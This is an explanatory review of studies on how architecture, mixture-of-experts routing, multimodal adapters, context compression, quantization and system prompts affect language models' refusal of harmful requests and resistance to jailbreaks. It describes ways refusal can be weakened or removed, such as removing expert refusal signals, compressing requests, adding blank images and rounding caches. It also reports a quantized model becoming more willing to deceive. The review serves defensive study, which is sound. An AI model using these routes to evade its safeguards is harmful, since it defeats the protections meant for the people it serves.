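Around 2020, researchers were trying to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels have been changed too little for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The usual defence, adversarial training, creates such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Robustness is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly.

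Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, changed only the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the output of each unit. The common choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A smooth alternative is

*f*(*x*) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(α*x*))

whose slope, 1/(1 + e^(−α*x*)), rises gradually. In a standard network called ResNet-50, this function raised robustness from 33.0% to 38.7%. Another smooth function, SILU, raised it to 42.3% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images.

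Much of the gain came from better training. When Xie and colleagues used the smooth function's slope only to calculate gradients during training and kept ReLU in the finished network, robustness still rose to 36.9%, which was 3.9 of the 5.7 points that the smooth function added. So even a change to the architecture alone can work largely by changing what the network learns.

The benefit did not carry over to a different set-up. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network on a dataset of small images. Its robustness was 53.6% with ReLU, 54.3% with a smooth function of the kind shown above, and 52.2% with GELU, another smooth function, which had added more than five points in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

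Routine training settings mattered more. Pang and colleagues found that slightly changing the weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights at each update, could cut robustness by more than 7%. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, cut robustness from 53.6% to 48.9%. Earlier papers had used different settings even with the same architecture, so some of the improvements credited to new methods may have come from the settings.

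The numbers do not apply to chat models, because a classifier does not refuse requests. Hidden differences in training are also a problem for chat models, and probably a worse one, because developers rarely publish all their settings.

### A comparison of 32 open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, on five collections of harmful prompts. Each model's score was its highest attack success rate under any of several attacks on each collection, averaged over the five collections. The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all mixture-of-experts models that reason before they answer.

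Dense Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models with 12 to 27 billion weights did better than several larger mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, including one with 235 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of MoE remains unclear, because the developers' training data and safety work are not comparable. Size had no consistent effect. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in the Gemma family, but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers judge that reasoning ability and training matter more than size or architecture.

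Their data include one fairly closely matched pair, the dense Qwen3-32B and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B, which come from the same developer and series and have nearly the same total number of weights. On SORRY-Bench, which in this study included jailbreak prompts, ASR with reasoning off was 7.0% for the dense model and 6.5% for the MoE. With reasoning on, it was 21.9% for the dense model and 15.4% for the MoE. This is only one pair, and the two models' later training may have differed, but these results don't suggest that an MoE design weakens resistance.

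Training produced much larger differences between models with the same architecture. The table shows three pairs under attacks of one type.

| Starting model | Later version | Prompts | ASR of starting model | ASR of later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Developer's own reasoning version, July 2025 | SORRY-Bench | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | SORRY-Bench | 16.1% | 9.0% |
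| Llama 3.1 70B | Trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | AdvBench | 7.9% | 58.6% |

The models in the last two rows were distilled using a similar method, and their resistance changed in opposite directions. Li and colleagues describe a systematic loss of safety from this kind of distillation, but the Qwen3-8B result is an exception.

Several of the models can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same architecture and weights. Across four such models, average ASR on SORRY-Bench was 9.3% without reasoning and 16.3% with it. Most of that increase comes from the scoring rule, which counted a reply as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. When only the final answers were scored, the average with reasoning was 10.8%.

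Reasoning clearly helped models resist the study's strongest attack. GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful replies on AdvBench when it reasoned fully, but the attack succeeded on 35.2% of prompts when it did not. Of the two Ministral 3 versions, however, the one without special training in reasoning was consistently safer. The benefit of reasoning therefore depends on the attack and on how the developer trained the model to reason.

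### Where refusal sits in a mixture of experts

Each layer of a dense language model ends with a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. In an MoE, the experts are a bank of such networks that takes its place. The router gives each expert a probability *p*ₑ based on the token's current activations *x*, keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

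*y* = Σ *p*ₑ FFNₑ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

Each expert is either used or not, so a slight change in *x* can replace one expert with another. Attention, which moves information between tokens, usually isn't split into experts.

If a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model produced most refusals, a small change to them or to the router could remove refusal, much as silencing a few dozen attention heads did in dense models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for such "safety experts" in three models. They recorded which expert ranked first in each layer for the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE, most experts ranked first about equally often for both kinds of prompt, but a few ranked first much more often for one kind. Mixtral showed little of this pattern.

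The table shows concentration as entropy, which is lower when fewer experts account for the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. These figures come from tests without a system prompt.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token | Entropy, counting only the top expert | Entropy, counting all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
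| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Counting all the chosen experts instead of only the top one removes much of the concentration in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. In GPT-OSS-20B, the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so there is little reason to count it alone. Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts have to be generalists because each layer has only eight of them.

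An expert may often handle harmful prompts without causing refusals. To test this, the researchers removed the refusal signal of a single expert and compared the rise in harmful answers with the rise from removing the refusal direction from a whole layer. One expert gave 78% of the full effect on average when they could choose from the apparent safety experts in any layer, and 54% when they had to use the layer where the full intervention worked best. But the apparent safety experts had a larger effect than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS-20B. The refusal signal is thus unevenly spread over many experts and layers, and routing counts are an unreliable guide to where it is strongest.

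Some of the signal also bypasses the experts. In Mixtral, with the layer fixed, one expert produced 49% of the full effect without a system prompt, but only 9% and 1% under two system prompts with safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts carry the refusals a model learned in training, while attention carries those prompted by system instructions, but they did not test this by isolating attention.

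### Safety training that takes account of routing

A mixture-of-experts model could learn to refuse in two ways. Its experts could change how they respond to harmful requests, or its router could send those requests to experts that already refuse. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary safety training relies heavily on rerouting, which leaves the other experts as unsafe as before.

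Their alternative, RASA, scores each expert by how much more often it is active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain form:

Δₑ = P(*e* active | successful jailbreak) − P(*e* active | refused request)

RASA trains only the highest-scoring experts to refuse, with the router fixed. It then trains only the router, so that jailbreak prompts follow the same routes as requests the model refuses.

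To see how much ordinary training depends on rerouting, the researchers trained all of OLMoE's weights on refusals, then made the model use its original routing while it read each prompt. The table shows the share of harmless replies under three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Ordinary training, original routing | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
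| Scrambled text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 96% |

Restoring the old routing removed between 51% and 73% of the improvement from ordinary training. The rest remained, so the experts had also become safer.

The test favours RASA because its experts were trained under the original routing. Ordinary training changes the router and the experts together, so they may come to depend on each other for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The ordinary run was also crude, raising refusals of harmless requests to between 50% and 97%. Gentler training could change how much of the improvement depends on routing.

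Liang and colleagues also tested whether they had chosen the right experts. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. This is weak evidence, because RASA changes only the experts it selects, so most random experts had little training to undo. Better support comes from a separate method, which traces each expert's influence on the output and selected similar experts. The two sets had an overlap score of 0.58 to 0.66, where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.07.

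The routing result also held in Mixtral, where restoring the original routing after ordinary training cut the share of harmless replies by about 40 percentage points. Refusal can therefore depend on routing even in a model where no small group of experts stands out.

An adaptive attack designed to avoid the retrained experts succeeded 12% of the time after RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training and 85% on the original model. But training against one kind of jailbreak did not reliably protect against others. After training on persuasion alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to every persuasion prompt, but to only 0% and 6% of the prompts for the other two kinds of jailbreak.

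### Small numerical differences

Rounding errors can have larger effects in an MoE than in a dense model because routing is all or nothing. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded the same weights into two programs, one for training models and one for running them. The programs do the same calculations but round differently. They compared the probabilities the two programs gave to the 256 most likely next tokens at 6,000 points in generated text.

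They did this for a dense Qwen1.5 model and an MoE from the same series. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 (a factor of about 1.65 in probability) in 0.003% of cases for the dense model and 9.87% for the MoE. On average, the programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the MoE's 24 layers, and they chose the same experts in every layer at only 8% of the points.

The gap arises partly because the programs choose different experts. The difference exceeded 0.5 in 18.5% of cases where their choices differed in seven or more layers, but also in 4.5% of cases where their choices matched in all 24. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may carry forward, but could not isolate that effect.

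Most of the 256 tokens at each point are ones the model would almost never generate, so the tokens it did generate are more relevant to behaviour. The log-odds differed by more than 1 for about one in 90 of these generated tokens in the MoE and one in 3,600 in the dense model. A shift of 1 would raise a 12% chance of complying to 27% or lower it to about 5%.

Yu and colleagues did not measure refusals or jailbreaks. The differences centred on zero, so they would probably change some borderline replies in each direction without greatly changing the average ASR. The differences suggest that two services running the same MoE could answer the same prompt differently. Rounding the weights more coarsely, as quantization does, might disturb routing further.

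### Image and audio adapters

Developers often extend a finished language model to images or sound by adding an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and an adapter, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can process. They usually train the language model further on the new kind of data. A loss of resistance to jailbreaks could therefore come from the new components or from the extra training.

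Testing the extended model on text alone helps separate the two, because the new component then has nothing to process. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, did this with text prompts from HarmBench.

| Language model | ASR before | Extended version | Added inputs | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | Qwen2-VL | Images and video | 11.4% |
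| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-OneVision | Images | 34.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-Video | Images and video | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.5% | Qwen2-VL | Images and video | 11.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | LLaVA-1.5 | Images | 44.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 8.2% | Qwen2-Audio | Audio | 0.0% |

These changes must come mainly from the extra training. One language model, Qwen2-7B, became slightly safer or much less safe depending on who extended it and with what data. The audio model's perfect score may mean that it became worse at answering rather than more cautious, since its scores for mathematics and following instructions also fell.

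Images can weaken refusal further. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that even a blank image can lead a vision-language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In the paper's own tests, a version of LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe replies to 50.4% of harmful prompts that came with images. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA before the extra training, gave unsafe replies to 12.4% of harmful prompts with text alone. The 38-point gap therefore combines the effect of the images with that of the training, which also raised LLaVA-1.5's ASR in Zhu and colleagues' text-only test.

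Yang and colleagues suspected that the adapter's output was too unlike text to trigger refusal. They measured the distance between image and text activations in five models and found that it correlated with unsafe replies at 0.71. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance.

Their experiment is better evidence. Developers usually train the adapter first, with the language model frozen, and then train the whole system. Yang and colleagues changed only the first stage, adding a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors:

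total loss = captioning loss + α × (average squared distance between image and text vectors)

This reduced LLaVA's rate of unsafe replies from 50.4% to 44.8% without any safety data. The rate fell most for photographs that matched the request, from 68.3% to 52.0%, and barely changed on a test that hides the request in an image of text. Two other models had larger overall reductions, from 54.4% to 30.1% and from 39.5% to 30.6%.

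The architecture and the later training stayed the same, so these differences come from how the adapter learned to represent images. In LLaVA, however, the change closed only about a seventh of the gap with the text-only model.

### Context compressors

A context compressor turns a long text into a short set of vectors, which a chat model reads in place of the original tokens. This reduces the compute needed to process long documents. Developers train compressors to keep enough information to reconstruct the text, so the training doesn't reward preserving whatever triggers a refusal.

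In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed entire harmful requests and passed them to chat models. The table shows the share of 156 requests that each model refused.

| Chat model | Compressor | Refused as plain text | Refused after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
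| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusal rates also fell for all four models on HarmBench, by 5 to 41 percentage points. The judge checked only whether a model refused, so some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been too vague or confused to help anyone. In the examples Nguyen and Lin print, though, the models understood the compressed request and answered it.

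The ICAE results isolate the compressor's effect better than the ARC results do. The ARC compressors were designed for models without chat training, so Nguyen and Lin had to fine-tune them on a large collection of conversations, and those data could have contributed to the loss of resistance. For ICAE, they used compressors that its developers had already released for these chat models.

In the two models with ICAE, harmful requests that the models refused as plain text produced strong activity along the refusal direction. After compression, that activity fell to the level of requests that the models answer, which may explain why refusal fails.

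The models still had the ability to refuse. Nguyen and Lin added a refusal signal to the compressed vectors that appeared to contain harmful content, without retraining the chat model. On HarmBench, this raised Mistral's refusal rate from 16.5% to 57.5%, matching its rate on plain-text prompts. Refusals of harmless requests in their own test set stayed near zero.

Compressing the whole request is a stress test, since most systems compress only background documents and leave the user's question as text. When only the documents are compressed, how often the model still refuses probably depends on where the harmful content is and how the chat model was trained. Llama 2 and Mistral used the same type of compressor, but Llama 2 kept most of its refusals while Mistral lost most of its own. Training a compressor to preserve refusals as well as meaning might avoid much of the loss.

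## Changes made at deployment: compression and system prompts

People often use a model that differs from the one its developer tested. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) points out that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. Such a copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space and is nearly as capable, but few people check anything besides size and capability. Companies that run models on servers may also round the values a model stores during a conversation, and they usually write their own system prompt.

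### How rounding works

Quantization programs usually round weights in small groups. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits allow 16 values, so the program divides the range into 15 steps of 0.05 and moves each weight to the nearest value. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, an error of −0.02, and a weight of −0.07 becomes −0.05, an error of +0.02. Eight bits allow 255 steps, which makes the errors about 17 times smaller.

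The most extreme weights set the size of the steps. If the largest weight in the group were 1.20 instead of 0.45, each step would be 0.10 and the typical error would double for every weight in the group. Smaller groups limit this problem, but the program must store a step size and an offset for each group. A "4-bit" copy with groups of 64 therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight.

In two of Kaya's models, the rounding error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% as large as the matrix itself. Random changes of about that size keep a model inside the safety basin, so if rounding errors act like random noise, they should not affect refusal.

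### Real and random errors of the same size

To test this, Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals in November 2026, using two main tests set in advance. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts that had not been used in earlier exploration, and let the model begin its own reply.

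An 8-bit copy served as a control because its errors are too small to affect how well the model predicts ordinary text. But in the first test, only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge model changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore not evidence of weaker refusal, so Kaya compared overall rates.

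The table shows how the 4-bit copies differed from the originals, in percentage points.

| Model | Compliance with held-out jailbreaks | Harmful continuations of a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |

Only two of these shifts were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often (24.2%, up from 18.0%), and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Qwen3-4B had seemed 10 percentage points more compliant after rounding on an earlier set of 200 jailbreaks, but most of that gap disappeared on the held-out prompts.

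The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written them, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The judge and the human labels disagreed mostly about replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to help.

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak than the original did (15.2% compared with 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance.

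Kaya then tested whether the shifts came from the size of the rounding error or from its pattern. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy is *W* + *E*. Kaya built models with weights *W* + *aE*, where *a* was ½, 2 or −1. Setting *a* to −1 reverses every error, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.02 falls by 0.02 instead. Kaya also built six models with random errors as large as *E*. In three of them, the errors were the real ones shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and in the other three they were random noise.

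| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors (three models) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three models) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
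| Average of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The size of the error alone does not explain its effect, because the reversed and random errors did not move each model in the same direction as the real one. The random errors' effects averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect. Neither reversed error had a significant effect alone, but the effect of each differed clearly from that of the real error.

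A first-order approximation accounts for this pattern. If *f* is the rate of compliance and ∇*f* its gradient with respect to the weights, then for small changes

*f*(*W* + *aE*) ≈ *f*(*W*) + *a*(∇*f* · *E*)

Doubling *a* doubles the effect and changing the sign of *a* reverses it, which is roughly what Kaya found. An error at right angles to ∇*f* has no first-order effect, whatever its size. Random errors are as likely to point along ∇*f* as against it, so their effects cancel on average.

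The result does not show that rounding generally weakens or strengthens refusal. Single random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B by as much as 7.3 points, so the 10.3-point shift from the real rounding error is large but not extraordinary. A 4-bit copy may be something like one draw from a wide range of outcomes, and six random errors are too few to measure that range well. The size of the error may also explain some of the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, where shuffled errors produced about half the real shift on average.

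Other 4-bit formats produce different errors and had different effects. AWQ, a common method that uses sample text to decide how to round, reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a format from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly. It uses about 5 bits per weight, but the extra bits do not explain the difference, because another 5-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.1 points. Movement along the refusal direction, which Kaya also measured, did not reliably predict which copies would behave differently.

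### Audits of many compressed copies

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger differences between formats. It tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. The table gives the largest change in refusal, in either direction, that a judge model found for each format.

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
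|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |

GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. Both had far larger effects than Q4_K_M, which uses a similar number of bits, and larger effects than even the 2-bit format.

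Kaya's results agree with these for Q4_K_M but not for AWQ. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks about as often as before compression. The two studies used different software and prompts, and each tested its own copy, so knowing that a copy was made with AWQ isn't enough to predict how it will behave. Q4_K_M has the better record in both studies, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks.

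Measured refusal rates also depend on the scoring method. For a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, the rates from the judge model and from a search for refusal phrases differed by 65 percentage points.

Tests in English can miss part of the loss of safety from compression. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares five compression methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. GPTQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, but from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the English share hardly changed, while the Arabic share fell from 81.4% to 72.3%.

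### Why quality scores miss the change

People who compress models usually check that the compressed model still writes and answers well. A test of harmless questions doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a model that no longer refuses anything could still get a perfect score.

Kadadekar compared quality scores with safety measures in 36 pairings, and in every one, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. In nine copies, refusals fell by at least ten points although quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points on a score that compares answers with reference texts, but its refusals fell by 68 points on one of the audit's measures.

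Kadadekar found that changes in the refusals were a better warning sign. Copies that refused less often also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four such changes flagged all ten copies of greatest concern (the nine above and one borderline case) and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the weights and threshold using those same copies, so the score may work less well on new ones.

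Likelihood, the probability a model assigns to a reference text, is a finer measure, but it can also miss changes in jailbreak resistance. At half the real rounding error, Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B assigned almost the same likelihood to ordinary replies, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Among the three full 4-bit copies, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in likelihood and the largest shift under jailbreaks.

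Different kinds of safety behaviour can also change separately. In *Jagged Robustness* (November 2026), Agnihotri, Xu and Vath gave Qwen3-4B four sets of 300 prompts and used a judge model to score the replies.

| Behaviour | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ (4-bit) | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Answers ordinary user requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
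| Goes along with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Fulfils harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The plain 4-bit copy followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original but scored 11 points higher on willingness to deceive. AWQ reduced instruction-following the most, yet that copy fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that deception, refusal and instruction-following degrade independently. The rise in deception is the strongest evidence for this. The rise in harmful replies is weaker evidence because it amounts to only 13 requests out of 300, and Kaya's 8-bit control shows that verdicts on single prompts change easily.

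A higher ASR can also mean that a compressed copy has stopped working. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that the judge counted as fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. The share of repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance may have been gibberish. In a more extreme case, reported by Al Hakim and colleagues, Gemma-7B compressed with SmoothQuant wrote only irrelevant or invalid text but scored an ASR of 100% on two safety benchmarks.

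### Rounding the stored conversation

Companies also often compress a model's key-value cache by rounding the numbers in it, which leaves the weights unchanged. For every earlier token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Companies round these numbers because the cache grows with the conversation and can take up more memory than anything else.

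Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the KV cache in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They then measured how often each model complied with plainly worded harmful requests it had refused before the rounding. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits.

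Qwen's loss is the largest of the 4-bit results but also the easiest to notice. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, and the model could no longer follow most instructions. Mistral-7B is more worrying for a company that monitors only quality, because its perplexity rose by just 3%.

The problem also occurs in software that companies use. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, with the cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. These formats use some of their bits to record the scale of each number, which leaves fewer for its digits. The coarser format removed 30.3% of refusals and the finer one 7.1%, while 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced values removed 0.2%.

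Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to outliers. The cache has many channels, or positions in each list of numbers, and some vary over a much wider range than others. If all the channels in a layer share one step size, the widest sets it, and a narrow channel may keep only a few distinct values. Squared rounding error grows with the square of the step size, so giving each channel its own step size removes this share of the error in the channels that matter for refusal:

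1 − (average of *R*c² over those channels) / *R*²

*R*c is a channel's range and *R* is the widest range in the layer. Giving each channel its own step size removes 99% of the refusal channels' error if their ranges are a tenth of the widest, but only 19% if they are nine-tenths of it.

Perplexity can miss the damage because it reflects all of the model's activity, while refusal depends on a few directions in that activity. If the signal along those directions is weak, noise that is negligible overall can swamp it.

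Different models therefore needed different repairs. The table shows four of the models, each with its cache rounded to the number of bits at which refusal had begun to fail.

| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Refusals lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First two layers kept at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Separate step size for every 64 channels | 2.7% | 3% |
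| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers kept at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Separate step size for every 64 channels | 7.3% | 3% |

Smaller groups hardly helped Qwen, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals. Xu and colleagues say that a diagnostic that takes about 35 minutes on a GPU predicted the right kind of repair for all nine of their main models. However, for several of the models, including Mistral-7B, they used a simpler repair than their own rule prescribes, which makes that record less impressive.

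### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

If refusal depends on a small share of the weights, leaving those weights unrounded should preserve it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Q-resafe*, using the SNIP score to choose the weights. Across six random-sampling settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit AWQ raised ASR by 4.5 to 17.3 points, but keeping the critical weights at 16 bits held ASR within 1.3 points of the original. In Gemma-7B, the same protection cut the rise from 6 or 7 points to less than one.

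The highest attack success rate (ASR) reported for Llama-2 after AWQ quantization, 42.4%, should be compared with the original model's 25.1%, because both were measured under a setting chosen to expose weaknesses. The 0.3% reported for the original model comes from default sampling. Rounding may not explain all of the increase from 25.1%, because an 8-bit copy with much smaller rounding errors reached 39.1%.

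Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model as part of quantization, here on ten harmless conversations. Llama-2's ASR rose to 16.9–42.3% at 4 bits and 15.1–41.7% at 8 bits. Since the number of bits made little difference, most of the harm probably came from the training.

The full version of Q-resafe retrains the compressed model. It collects replies to the same prompts from the original model and the compressed copy, then uses DPO to make the copy more likely to produce the original's replies relative to its own. The table shows how updating different shares of the weights affects a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat.

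| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Updating only the critical weights saved time but did not make the model safer than updating all the weights. The first row only shows what happens without any repair, though the paper treats it as evidence that identifying critical weights is essential.

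Al Hakim and colleagues scored weights differently, subtracting each weight's importance for general ability from its importance for safety:

score = *I*safe − β*I*general

*I* is the average squared gradient of a loss, and β sets the balance between the two. They added a similar score for fairness, kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The average is therefore 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the copy is still about 70% as large as the original. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4 bits.

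On a set of English requests that models should refuse, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 6.1% in the original, 6.0% after ordinary AWQ, 4.3% with 60% of the weights protected and 4.8% with 20% protected. Ordinary AWQ did no damage on this test, so there was none to repair. In Arabic, the share of safe replies was 31.9% in the original, 24.7% after AWQ and 89.1% with protection. Protection can only keep weights as they were, which should restore the original's behaviour but doesn't explain why the protected copy was so much safer than the original. The researchers did not test adaptive jailbreaks.

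### Ordinary system prompts

A company that uses an unmodified model still has to decide how to instruct it. In August 2026, Park and colleagues tested how much the system prompt affects the success of three attacks on seven open models. Besides PAIR, they used LAA, which relies on the target's next-token probabilities, and AutoDAN, which evolves human-written prompts. They generated each attack prompt against the model in its default state, then reused it unchanged under five system prompts, each describing one personality trait, such as openness or conscientiousness.

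The first figure in each table cell is the default ASR, and the range covers the five personalities. Each figure comes from 50 requests at temperature zero, so one request changes it by two percentage points.

| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% (0–8%) | 2% (10–58%) | 16% (16–18%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% (0–14%) | 14% (6–38%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% (4–6%) | 88% (72–84%) | 0% (0–0%) |
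| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% (2–12%) | 90% (38–86%) | 54% (2–58%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% (12–18%) | 92% (90–96%) | 86% (76–90%) |
| Mistral-7B | 16% (12–26%) | 98% (92–100%) | 8% (8–20%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% (26–40%) | 96% (94–98%) | 82% (82–86%) |

At least one personality raised ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations, but most changes were small. ASR moved more than 20 points from the default in only four combinations. In one, the conscientious personality raised it from 2% to 58% in Llama-2-7B under LAA. In another, the agreeable personality lowered it from 54% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B under AutoDAN. Changes of a few points could easily reflect the kind of instability that Kaya saw in the 8-bit copies.

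No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious prompt raised Llama-2-7B's ASR by 56 points under LAA, lowered it by two points under PAIR, and left it unchanged under AutoDAN. Without an attack, every model refused every request under every system prompt, so a test of plain requests would have found no difference between the prompts.

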